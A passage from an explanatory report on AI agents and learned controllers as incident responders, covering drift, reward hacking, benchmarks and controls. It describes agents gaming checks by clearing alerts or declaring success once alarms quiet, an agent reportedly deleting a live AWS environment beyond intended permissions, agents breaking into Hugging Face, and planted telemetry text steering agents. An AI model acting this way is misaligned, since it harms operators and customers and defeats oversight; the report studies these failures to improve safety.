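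The outages may not even be evidence of drift, which would mean that the risk per patch had gone up because people were testing less. Suppose each patch has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an outage. A company that installs 60 patches in a month has about a 6 percent chance of at least one outage, while a company that installs 1,200 with the same care has about a 70 percent chance. Companies could check for drift by comparing outages per patch over the past two years, but none of them appears to have published the figures.

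Rasmussen mostly had in mind the pressure to save money and effort, whereas these teams were under pressure to prevent break-ins, so they were trading one kind of safety for another. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall. If he is right, accepting some outages now may be reasonable.

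### Drift at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's theory to the companies that develop the most advanced AI. They look for four mechanisms and find signs of all of them: pressure to release products, false assurance from past success, organisational divisions that keep safety information from decision-makers, and declining outside oversight. For example, companies write and enforce their own safety policies, and several safety researchers have resigned publicly, complaining that products were put ahead of safety.

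Barkett and colleagues say that "consistency is not proof". Organisations that are learning under difficult conditions could produce the same resignations and policy changes. They chose their three historical cases (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX) because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which means all three ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure.

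The proposed test is more useful than the analogy. Researchers would collect successive versions of each company's safety policies and record whether each change made the rules stricter or looser. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, but if they are normalising risk, the rules should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release. The results could be hard to interpret, because if rivals release models every few weeks, almost any policy change will come soon after a release.

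Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that people usually knew about the hazards behind major disasters but failed to act for social, political or economic reasons. They therefore want AI developers to pay more attention to incentives, internal dissent and clear responsibility, and less to benchmark scores, which measure a component and not the system around it. Their examples show that these problems recur across industries, but Kroll and colleagues, too, start from disasters and work back to their causes.

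Drift is harder to measure at an AI company than in a playbook. The failover script came with a standard that the standby be no more than five seconds behind, and anyone can compare the current delay with that limit. AI companies are still writing their standards. Barkett and colleagues observe that industry practice then becomes the baseline, so practice can gradually decline and still meet the companies' own rules.

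## What changes when the response is learned instead of written?

A reviewer who doubts the failover script can open it, find the line that promotes the standby, and ask what happens if the standby is ten minutes behind. A learned response has no such line, so the reviewer has to read something else. A common fault, a disk filling up on a database server, shows what that can be.

### One full disk

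The online shop's primary database keeps a record of every change until the standby has copied it. One night, network maintenance cuts the standby off. The change records pile up and push disk use past 90 percent. The disk will be full in about two hours, and the database will then stop accepting orders. Reconnecting the standby would solve the problem, and adding disk space would postpone it.

The shop has a written script for this. When disk use passes 90 percent, the script deletes log files more than seven days old, and if use is still above 90 percent after five minutes, it calls the on-call engineer. A reviewer could have read the whole script in a minute. It can take only those two actions, and the people who wrote it set the conditions for each months ago. That night it deletes some unrelated logs, then wakes the engineer, who has nearly two hours to find the broken link.

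Now suppose the company replaces the script with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, gets a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers give the policy readings of disk use, growth and traffic, and four possible actions: delete old logs, delete change records, add disk space, or call an engineer. They train it on thousands of simulated full disks. It loses one point for every minute the disk is above 90 percent full and 1,000 points if the disk fills up. An engineer usually needs 30 minutes and adding disk space takes ten, but deleting the change records takes one. In the simulator, the standby has always copied those records already, so deleting them does no harm.

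On the night of the maintenance, the policy deletes the change records. The alert clears within a minute and the shop keeps selling, but the standby can no longer catch up. The shop has no spare database until engineers rebuild the standby from a full copy. A reviewer could have read the four actions, the scoring rule and the test results, and a good one might have asked about a disconnected standby. But the policy learned in training to respond to readings like these with a deletion, so there was no written rule for that response that a reviewer could have read.

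An AI agent would get an account on the server, access to the company's tickets, and an instruction to resolve disk alerts and keep the shop running. A reviewer could read the instruction, the permissions and the transcripts of earlier incidents. The agent could do anything its account allows, and it would choose each step during the incident based on what the last command returned. It might find the maintenance ticket and reconnect the standby, which would be a better result than the script or the policy achieved. It might also delete the change records or raise the alert's limit to 95 percent.

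### Actions that nobody listed

Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's authority by the tools it can read with, the tools it can change things with, and the checks it cannot bypass. A company can list all of these beforehand, but not everything the agent might do with them, because the agent can combine actions in many ways. With only ten commands and exactly five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences. Moving the change records to a spare disk is sensible, and so is clearing that disk to make room, but doing them in that order destroys the records.

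Listing what an automated controller must not do is also hard. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe how DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane used a learned controller to run the cooling plant at two sites. The sites' managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but they had great difficulty naming every limit in advance. The controller ended up with 59 limits on its actions and 24 on readings such as temperatures. Sometimes the limits on actions together ruled out every action, and the engineers had to ask the managers which limits they really needed.

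### Behaviour outside the training conditions

A reader can trace what a script will do when the standby is disconnected, even if its author never thought of that case. Training adjusts a policy only through the situations that occur in training. In any other situation, the policy still produces an action, and without some added measure of uncertainty, nothing marks that action as a guess.

A learned model can test well and still be unable to predict the effect of changing a setting, which a controller needs to know. Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of records from the existing rule-based controller, which had kept many settings the same throughout. Their model learned to predict energy use from the conditions and often ignored the proposed settings, yet its predictions fitted the records well. The engineers checked for this problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing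 the predicted effect with the one they expected.

Untried actions also tend to look better than they are. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a policy trained only on past records can overestimate the value of actions outside those records. Suppose a familiar action is worth 60 points and ten untried ones are each worth 50, but the estimates for the untried ones are wrong by anything from −20 to +20. The highest of those ten estimates will average about 66, so a policy that picks the highest estimate will usually pick an action worse than the familiar one.

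Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising actions that differ from those in the records. Too strong a penalty would produce a policy that only imitates the old controller, so they also train a model of the room's heat flows. The model must obey a basic symmetry of physics, which makes its predictions more reliable where records are scarce.

Conditions also change after training. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensor readings drifted over time, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Recalibration makes the readings more accurate, but it can also take a policy outside the conditions it learned in. In Penn State's *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers*, the researcher Zuo, who was presenting his own team's alternative, says that existing AI cooling products "cannot effectively react to unfamiliar situations".

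### Stand-in goals

The company in the disk example wanted a working shop with safe data, but it scored the policy on how many minutes the disk spent above 90 percent. That score is a stand-in goal, a measurable quantity that usually tracks what people want. Recovery time is another. If a real repair takes 20 minutes and raising the alert's limit takes ten seconds, raising the limit will get a better score when the score is based on how quickly alerts clear.

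Reward hacking is when a system satisfies a measure without doing what the measure stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem in agents partly to scoring only the final state, which leaves the steps in between unconstrained. People do this too, as when a team with a recovery-time target closes tickets early. A system in training can find such shortcuts more thoroughly than people do because it tries so many actions.

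Some tests of AI agents use a similar stand-in. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) note in *Incident-Arena* that an earlier benchmark, ITBench, counts an incident as fixed when its alert clears. Their test has 20 tasks with faults in running applications. An agent passes only if the service stays healthy for three minutes under continuing traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent has changed nothing it shouldn't have.

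In 1,638 of Fu and colleagues' 3,000 trials, the agent took every action in the reference repair, but only 59 percent of those trials passed. In 340 of the failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Often a backlog or damaged records remained. They write that agents tend to declare success "once the alarm is quiet".

This can happen without any attempt to cheat. In a separate check, Fu and colleagues had an outside process re-create a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. The fault was still reported as fixed in 11 of 17 runs. In each of those 11, a test write had happened to succeed before the fault returned, and that one write served as a proxy for a working database.

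Giving agents a way to report a problem can reduce deliberate shortcuts. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents built on eight frontier models tests they could not legitimately pass. Reward hacking fell from 23.6 percent to 5.3 percent when the agents had a tool for reporting the defect and a policy against cheating. Coding tests differ from live operations, but the result suggests that a disk agent should at least be able to report that it can't find a safe repair.

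### Model updates and repeated runs

A script stays the same until somebody edits it, but an agent's behaviour can change when the supplier replaces its model, even if the operator leaves the playbook instruction "investigate disk alerts and free space safely" unchanged.

Fu and colleagues tested two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, with the same version of the software that connects a model to its tools. The average pass rate barely changed, but the newer model did better on ten tasks, worse on six and the same on four.

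| Fault | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Too few database connections and a full job queue | 27% | 67% |
| Message service never releases a lock | 27% | 67% |
| Wrong time limit on database queries | 53% | 20% |
| Stalls every minute, then slow messages | 60% | 27% |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 37% | 39% |

Each model had only 15 attempts per task, and these rows show some of the largest changes, so luck probably explains part of them. Still, an operator who had watched the older model handle the time-limit fault would have had little reason to expect the same from the newer one, and could not have seen this in the average.

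The same model can also give different results for the same fault, because language models usually select each word partly at random and a live system never returns exactly the same data twice. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, passed 59 percent of its attempts. Fu and colleagues calculate that its chance of passing a task three times in a row averages 41 percent. That average would be 59 percent if the model always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, and about 21 percent if it had the same chance of passing every task. So the model is fairly consistent on many faults and unpredictable on others.

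Reinforcement learning can add both kinds of change by design. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling policy every day, and the policy sometimes selected a less certain action at random to collect more varied data.

### Learned cooling in real buildings

The best-known claim in this field, Google's 2016 report of a 40 percent cut in cooling energy using a neural network's recommendations, is weaker than it sounds. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, though it does count the trials by Luo and colleagues.

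Those trials were well designed. At each site, the learned policy and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The engineers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The policy used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and it kept readings within their limits about as often as Trane's controller. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the policy had fewer options. The trials covered only two sites and were run by the companies that built the system.

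The policy had an explicit way of handling doubt. Every five minutes it considered about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Several neural networks, trained from different starting points, predicted the effects of each one. The policy then kept only the combinations that met this condition for every limited reading:

average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

α sets how cautious the policy is. Suppose the limit is 25 °C, the average prediction is 24 °C, the spread is 0.8 °C and α is 2. The cautious estimate is 24 + 2 × 0.8 = 25.6 °C, so the policy rejects that combination even though the average is within the limit. If no safe action remained, the old controller took over. The building's own system also checked each action and could modify it.

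Networks trained on the same records can agree with each other and all be wrong, so a small spread in their outputs is an imperfect sign that they are right.

Zhan and colleagues went further by running their policy in a working data centre in China for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. The operator first let them control four of a room's 11 cooling units, then six, then all of them. They report savings of 14 to 21 percent compared with the usual controllers, and no violations of the temperature limits. On a small test installation, two rival learned controllers used less energy than other methods but let temperatures rise too high.

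Their comparison is weaker than alternating days, though, because in the longest test the policy ran for two weeks and the old controllers ran for the next two. The savings also cover only the units that blow cold air into the room. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly, which can increase energy use in the plant that chills the water. The training score penalized this increase, but the published figure doesn't include it.

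Both projects combined the learned part with ordinary engineering. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that another cooling system had far fewer temperature violations when its policy first learned to imitate existing control and then had its actions corrected before use than when a policy only lost points for violations. *LC-Opt* (2025) describes another planned precaution, for liquid cooling: a "shadow mode" in which software logs the policy's actions beside those of the existing controller without carrying out the policy's actions.

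### A simulated power grid

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by switching connections so that power takes another route. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained controllers to do this on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Their controller acts only when a line's load passes a threshold, which is 98 percent of the line's limit in the basic version. It then simulates sequences of switching actions and takes the first action in the sequence that keeps the grid running longest.

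The best version kept the grid running for an average of 98.4 percent of each scenario, compared with 91.8 percent for a strong learned policy that doesn't look ahead and 10.5 percent for doing nothing. These figures average the best result from each of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. Real grids are also larger, with thousands of substations.

How long the grid survived depended heavily on the score used. With one point for every step survived, the grid lasted an average of 7,937 steps out of 8,064. With a score that combined costs, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the normal layout, it lasted 4,484. Adding more proxy measures to the score made the result worse.

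Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough for grid control. A version that searched without learned guidance did almost as well as the guided one and needed less training, so the search and hand-written rules may account for much of the skill. This is encouraging for operators, who could inspect the simulated futures behind an action more easily than the numbers inside a neural network. In real use, the researchers expect a controller to fall back on adjusting power stations when it has no switching options left.

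Other grid projects also combine learning with written rules. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a learned method that occasionally produces a layout the grid can't use. When that happens, a recovery procedure backtracks until it finds one that works. On a larger simulated grid, the strong baseline in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) adds safety rules to earlier winning approaches.

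### The case for a learned responder

The best argument for learned responses comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as the disturbances demand. If no response gives the same result for two different disturbances, then:

number of different results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

With 12 disturbances and three responses, the controller can't narrow the results to fewer than four, however it chooses its responses. If only one result is acceptable, the controller will sometimes fail.

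The disk script has very little variety in its responses, and none of them dealt with a disconnected standby. An agent that can read tickets, test connections and change settings has far more, so it may well handle cases that the script's author missed. This is consistent with the grid experiments, where removing duplicate actions helped the controller but cutting the list from 203 actions to 82 made it worse, probably because the cut removed unusual switching actions needed in rare emergencies.

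The law sets a minimum variety of responses for a controller, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the controller will select the right one. The law also doesn't require a separate response for each fault, since adding disk space helps no matter what is filling the disk. The script can also call an engineer, who can respond in an enormous variety of ways, so the fair comparison is between the agent and the combination of script and engineer.

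In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein accepts that the complexity of AI agents lets them do general repair work, but points out that it also makes their behaviour harder for people to reason about. He worries less about an agent that gives up and calls somebody than about one that keeps trying and makes the problem worse. Engineers would then have to untangle both the original fault and the agent's repairs, and might even have to fight the agent while they work.

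Whether an agent is better than a script can depend on how much trouble its mistakes cause. Suppose a company has 100 disk alerts a year. The script fixes 70 and calls an engineer for the other 30. Each call takes half an hour, for a total of 15 hours of trouble. An agent fixes 90, calls an engineer for eight, and does damage in two. Its eight calls take four hours, so the agent is better if each damaging case causes less than five and a half hours of trouble on average. But with two such cases a year, the company would need many years to measure that average, and each model update would make the earlier cases a less reliable guide.

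### What the theories would have to revise

Allison's rule that yesterday's behaviour is the best guide to today's is much less reliable for an agent whose model changed overnight. His point that options are limited in advance still applies, but the agent is limited by its permissions and tools rather than by which plans it has rehearsed.

An agent restores some of the discretion that a script removes, so Feldman and Pentland's distinction between a routine's structure and its performance matters again. The agent might notice the slow Monday job and wait longer before restarting the cache. But unless somebody records that correction, the agent may make it one Monday and not the next, whereas engineers remember such corrections and tell their colleagues.

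Perrow looked for surprises in how parts interact, but a learned responder can surprise its operators by itself while every other part works normally. An agent with access to many systems can also connect parts that designers had kept separate. On the other hand, Perrow doubted that one organisation could combine local judgment with the speed that tight coupling requires. A capable agent might supply both, though so far this is only a possibility.

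When a response is learned, people studying drift have to examine a different record. Engineers can list a script's assumptions, but a trained policy's assumptions are in its training data, and nobody may have noticed, for example, that every standby in the simulation was connected. Vaughan showed that a run of successes can mislead people even when the design stays the same. Such a run is even weaker evidence if an earlier model achieved it.

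When the response is learned, analysts using Leveson's approach lose one useful step, because they can no longer read the controller's process model to find out why it might act unsafely. But her safety constraints don't depend on the reason. The constraint "Never destroy change records that the standby still needs" would protect the shop from a script, a policy or an agent. Checking the delete command is enough for the script, but an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it, so the constraint has to protect the records themselves.

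## How have AI agents done as first responders so far?

In December 2025, an AI agent with permission to change a live system was involved in an outage of AWS Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending. AWS employees and Amazon have since given different accounts of the cause.

### The Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro then decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the environment is roughly the machines and settings the service runs on). According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without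 human intervention and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal within about a day. It blamed user error, in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use), and denied that AI was the cause. It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage, databases or AI services, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* collects other statements in which Amazon said the region was one of its two in mainland China and called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

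Amazon and the Financial Times agree on the service, the month and the part of the world affected. They also agree that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Only the newspaper's sources reported the deletion and the 13-hour length of the interruption. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted or what Kiro had done.

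The accounts seem to conflict on supervision, since Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* may reconcile them. It reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. That would explain why the sign-off rule did not stop Kiro that day.

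### How both accounts can be true

The misconfigured role that Amazon described is a real cause of the damage, since Kiro presumably could not have deleted the environment with a properly configured one. But the misconfiguration only made the deletion possible. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent's own planning selected the deletion and no person did, which makes it an unchosen action.

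Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that the same accident could happen without AI, not that it would be equally likely. Nobody outside Amazon knows the real rates, but suppose an engineer with too many permissions deletes a live environment once in 10,000 repairs, and an agent with the same permissions does it once in 500. Every one of these outages would require the misconfigured role, so "user error" would accurately describe them all, even though using the agent makes them twenty times as common.

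If an engineer read Kiro's plan and accepted it, however, a person did choose the deletion, and the error was in the action as well as the permissions. Amazon's internal postmortem presumably records who approved what. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the engineer made the decision or was blamed for one they had little control over, which Elish calls being in a moral crumple zone.

### Other outages linked to AI tools

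The other cases at Amazon are much less clear. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees connected an earlier outage to Q Developer, an Amazon chatbot that helps engineers write code. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing only which division had the problem.

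In March 2026 the argument turned to outages on Amazon's shopping site. Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* covered a meeting about them, which Amazon described as part of normal business. In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. It said that an engineering team had made an error unrelated to AI in that incident, and that Amazon's systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon's explanation of the Cost Explorer outage was similar, in that an AI tool was in use, Amazon blamed human error, and the controls on what people could do were too loose.

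An AI tool's involvement in an outage is weak evidence that the tool caused it. Jacobs reports that Amazon wants 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If AI tools are used in half of all changes, about half of all outages caused by changes will involve one, even if the tools add no risk. "Coincidence" is therefore a reasonable explanation for an outage in which someone had merely used an AI tool, but a weaker one for the Cost Explorer outage, where the agent reportedly chose the step that took the service down.

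The small number of public cases is not very reassuring either, because other incidents may have gone unreported. The Cost Explorer outage was far too small for AWS to publish one of its summaries, and the public learned what Kiro had reportedly done because employees talked to a newspaper.

### Claude in Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic develops the Claude language models and has every reason to want an agent that can repair services. Its engineers have unlimited use of Claude and sit near the people who train it. But in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March 2026, Alex Palcuie said that people constantly ask him whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, and that the answer is "a no." He pointed out that his reliability team was still hiring.

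Palcuie divides incident response into observing, working out what the observations mean, deciding, and acting. He considers Claude superhuman at observing. On New Year's Eve, some requests to one of Anthropic's models began failing with internal errors, and he asked Claude to investigate:

1. Claude searched the last hour of errors and found a fault in the code that processes images.
2. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked at individual failing requests. The ones it examined contained exactly 22 images.
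3. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all had started that night.
4. Some 4,000 accounts had signed up in the same way, and the other 3,800 had never sent a request.
5. Claude concluded that this was fraud and told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors.

Palcuie said he would only have reported a bug to the team responsible for that code, without calling in the team that handles account abuse.

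Claude was much worse at working out causes. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess a whole conversation for each new word. If a cache is lost, the servers have to reprocess many conversations, and on a graph, requests roughly double at the moment errors appear. Each time Claude looked at such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers, when the problem was the cache. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about this to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude to make the same kind of mistake in situations the note doesn't cover.

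This is a false symptom like the kind that misled AWS's health checks, and an agent with permission to add servers would have acted on it. Palcuie said a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity explanation. But in another incident, a teammate with two or three months' experience used Claude to find the failing line of code before Palcuie had read two pages of logs. The engineers who gain the most speed from Claude may therefore be the least able to spot a wrong diagnosis.

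Palcuie worries about lost practice, as Bainbridge did, and also about incentives. Engineers woken by a fault have a strong reason to remove its cause. If an agent handles the alert every time without waking them, they lose that reason and the cause may remain.

This is one engineer's experience from early 2026, and newer models may be better at identifying causes. It is still useful evidence because he was speaking against his employer's commercial interest.

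### A first responder for failed builds

Another team at Anthropic already uses Claude as the first responder for the systems that automatically build, test and release the company's code. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra explains that Claude reads the alerts, decides whether to wake somebody, and has several subagents investigate. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within four minutes.

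Malhotra's account is compatible with Palcuie's, because Claude mostly investigates and people mostly make the repairs. One evening, 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a setting someone had changed that morning and judged it safe to change back. Malhotra asked a colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the tests were running again. Claude most often contributes to a repair by proposing a code change, which an engineer reviews and merges. A failed build also does less immediate harm than a failure of the service customers use.

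The figures measure only speed. Anthropic doesn't say what share of first analyses were correct, though Malhotra says that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time. Anthropic also sells the product he describes.

Malhotra has a separate agent that gradually turns new features on or off. It runs with his own permissions, which is also how Kiro reportedly got its access. Its task is much narrower and easier to reverse than Kiro's, but a narrow task doesn't limit what the permissions allow. In Malhotra's setup, Claude also adds an entry to a file of lessons after each incident and reads the file at the start of the next one. Zhao and colleagues warn about this kind of memory because one wrong diagnosis can later be used to support another. Palcuie's team has a partial remedy for its incident reports. Claude marks whatever it is unsure about, and nobody treats a report as official until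 a person has resolved every mark.

### What benchmarks have measured

Benchmarks support the view that agents find evidence more reliably than they establish causes. The scores for the first three tests in the table come from the survey by Zhao and colleagues, and the Incident-Arena score comes from Fu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA (2025) | Diagnose 335 failures from more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry | Best agent solved 11.34% |
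| OpenRCA 2.0 (2026) | Diagnose 500 cases in which the steps from cause to failure are labelled | Right service: 76.0%; verified path: 61.5%; all root causes: 20.7% |
| ORCA-bench (2026) | Complete 1,079 on-call tasks on a live test system | Invented causes in up to 40% of cases |
| Incident-Arena (2026) | Repair 20 faults in running applications | Best model passed 59% of attempts |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ in what an agent can see and do, and in what counts as success. Bilal and colleagues make the same point about OpenRCA and AIOpsLab, a 2025 test environment that runs live applications, injects faults, and has agents detect, locate, diagnose and repair them. The OpenRCA result also comes from models that are now quite old, so it probably understates what current agents can do.

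The drop within OpenRCA 2.0 is more informative than any single score because it compares results on the same set of cases. An agent can often name the right service by picking the one that looks most unhealthy, but it does much worse when it has to find everything that caused the failure. For example, an agent can correctly name the payment service whose new release fills up memory and still only restart it.

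Much of agents' success comes from their access to evidence. Zhao and colleagues cite comparisons on production incidents in which agents beat simpler assistants largely because they collected more data, not because they reasoned better about the same data. Written procedures also help, so companies that adopt agents may still need their runbooks. A system called Flow-of-Action, which guides its agents with standard operating procedures, located 64 percent of faults, compared with 35.5 percent for an agent free to choose its own steps.

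All these tests are probably easier than real outages in some respects. Benchmarks commonly inject one fault and have a known list of possible causes. The AWS disruption of October 2025 combined several faults, and nobody had listed its central race condition as a possible cause. Zhao and colleagues also note that agents may learn to recognise a benchmark's conventions.

### Do the tests penalise damage?

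Bilal and colleagues find that tests of AI in operations still mostly don't penalize unsafe actions when the final diagnosis is correct. Incident-Arena is a partial exception, because an agent fails a task if it changes something it shouldn't have. But the agent also fails if it does nothing, so deleting a database and asking for help lower its pass rate equally.

Suppose two agents each face 100 faults and each repair 60. The first hands the other 40 to an engineer. The second hands over 30 and damages the system in the remaining 10. Both have a pass rate of 60 percent. If each repair earns one point, each handover earns nothing and each case of damage loses ten, the first agent scores 60 and the second scores −40. Each company would have to decide the size of the penalty for itself, but a pass rate in effect sets it at zero.

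Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend penalising an unjustified attempt to change the system more than a needless query, and giving credit to an agent that stops because the decisive evidence is missing. Present scoring does little to penalise guessing, so a developer who trains or selects agents by pass rate may end up with agents that guess. This is another example of the stand-in-goal problem.

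### Misleading text in telemetry

Telemetry includes text from outside the company, which somebody may have written to mislead the agent reading it. Zhao and colleagues list this among the ways agents fail, because planted text can influence which tools an agent uses. They recommend filtering telemetry, treating it strictly as data, and keeping it separate from the agent's instructions. A simple script is much less exposed. An attacker may be able to make a server miss three health checks, but text in a log can't change the load balancer's response, which is to remove that server.

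Bilal and colleagues extend the warning about telemetry to tickets, runbooks and chat transcripts, which may be out of date even when nobody has tampered with them. They argue that an agent can use these sources as leads but should confirm each lead against independent evidence before proposing a change. They add that benchmarks with only clean and trustworthy incident descriptions are likely to make agents look safer than they are.

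Filtering is unlikely to be enough. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers on AI agents and security. They found that a model's safety training does not fully carry over once developers give the model tools and memory. No single defence did well on robustness, cost, scalability and coverage together, and stronger protection consistently took more time and computing. The added time is a particular problem for a first responder, whose appeal is largely its speed. They also found that agents built for defence often need human approval to act, which limits what a misled agent can do if the person approving has a way to check.

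### Who should take the first alert?

Two engineers who write about operations set out opposing views in August 2026. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should take every alert first. Companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore small warning signs, such as a slight rise in response times. If investigating costs almost nothing, a company can look into all of them. The agent would close false alarms, fix what it can, and call an engineer only for something genuinely new, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

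He suggests that a team start cautiously by giving an agent read access and pointing it at the team's noisiest alert. For two weeks, the agent posts its assessment before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent missed. This trial is safe and takes little effort, but it is easy to pass. If 198 of 200 alerts are false alarms, an agent that always answers "false alarm" will be right 99 percent of the time and miss both real problems. Engineers who read the agent's assessment first may also just agree with it. And because an agent with read access makes no repairs, the trial doesn't show whether it should be allowed to make them.

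Lorin Hochstein replied to Tane on Surfing Complexity. He expects some teams to follow the advice and their agents to fix many incidents, but he fears the remaining incidents, in which failed repairs leave people with a harder problem. Tane assumes that an agent will call for help when it is stuck. Hochstein is less sure, and cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as an example of unexpected behaviour. He also doubts that better models will be easier to predict. Engineers can usually predict what a colleague will do because they know how people think, but a more capable agent may not think more like a person.

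Hochstein is making a forecast and does not describe an outage that has already gone this way. The Cost Explorer case isn't a clear example, because no public account describes engineers struggling to undo a series of failed repairs. The evidence so far does bear on the assumption he questions, since an agent can ask for help only if it recognises that it is stuck. Claude's repeated capacity diagnosis and the invented causes in ORCA-bench were both wrong answers when expressing doubt would have been better. Anthropic's experience with failed builds, however, supports Tane's view that it helps to have an agent investigate first.

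The two men disagree more about repair than about investigation, and Tane's proposal is ambiguous about repair. He writes that an investigation should end in a proposed code change, which an engineer accepts or rejects, but he also promises that engineers will sleep. At night, a company can have both only if the repair can wait until an engineer wakes up. If it can't, either an engineer gets up to judge the agent's proposal, or the agent makes the change alone and Hochstein's worry applies in full.

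## Which designs keep operators in control, and what do they cost?

Engineers who let an AI agent make repairs at night can decide beforehand how much it may change, which changes must wait for a person, and how anyone can stop it. Most designs for these controls are older than AI agents and also work for scripts. Each design prevents only some failures.

### Caps and speed limits

A cap limits how much an automated response may change, and a speed limit sets how soon it may act again. Both keep a mistaken response from spreading faster than people can react, even if nobody has found the mistake. AWS announced a cap on load-balancer failover after October 2025.

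A single cap should cover every program that can do the same damage. Suppose three programs can each remove up to two servers from the ten-server website: the load balancer, a tool that installs updates, and a security program that isolates suspect machines. If the site normally runs at 50 percent of capacity and each program removes two servers on the same day, the remaining four would have to handle 125 percent of their capacity. A shared allowance of two servers would prevent this, but a routine update could use it up just before a server crashes, and the load balancer could not then remove the crashed server.

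Speed limits slow down correct responses too. If the load balancer can remove only one server every ten minutes, an engineer has 20 minutes between the first removal and the third. But if a bad release breaks five servers at once, the last one stays in service for 40 minutes.

A cap on the number of actions also doesn't help when a single action can do serious harm, such as deleting the shop's only database. For large changes, Bilal and colleagues recommend a canary rollout, in which software applies a change to a small part of the system first and reverses it if preset warning signs appear. This works for a new release that can be tried on one server in ten, but less well for a shared record that is either changed or unchanged, or for a defect that appears only under heavy load, like the one in Exchange Online.

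### Reversible actions first

The blast radius of an action is how much of a system it can damage. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare restarting a database with clearing a cache. Each might have a 70 percent chance of fixing a fault, but on scales from 0 to 1, the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. A responder that tries reversible actions first would clear the cache, check whether that helped, and restart the database only if it didn't.

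In the earlier full-disk example, this rule would have led the trained policy to add disk space before deleting any change records. The shop would have paid for some extra storage, and engineers would have had time to reconnect the standby.

How reversible an action is depends on the circumstances, though. Clearing a cache is harmless under light load, but under heavy load it can start a metastable failure, as in Huang and colleagues' database example.

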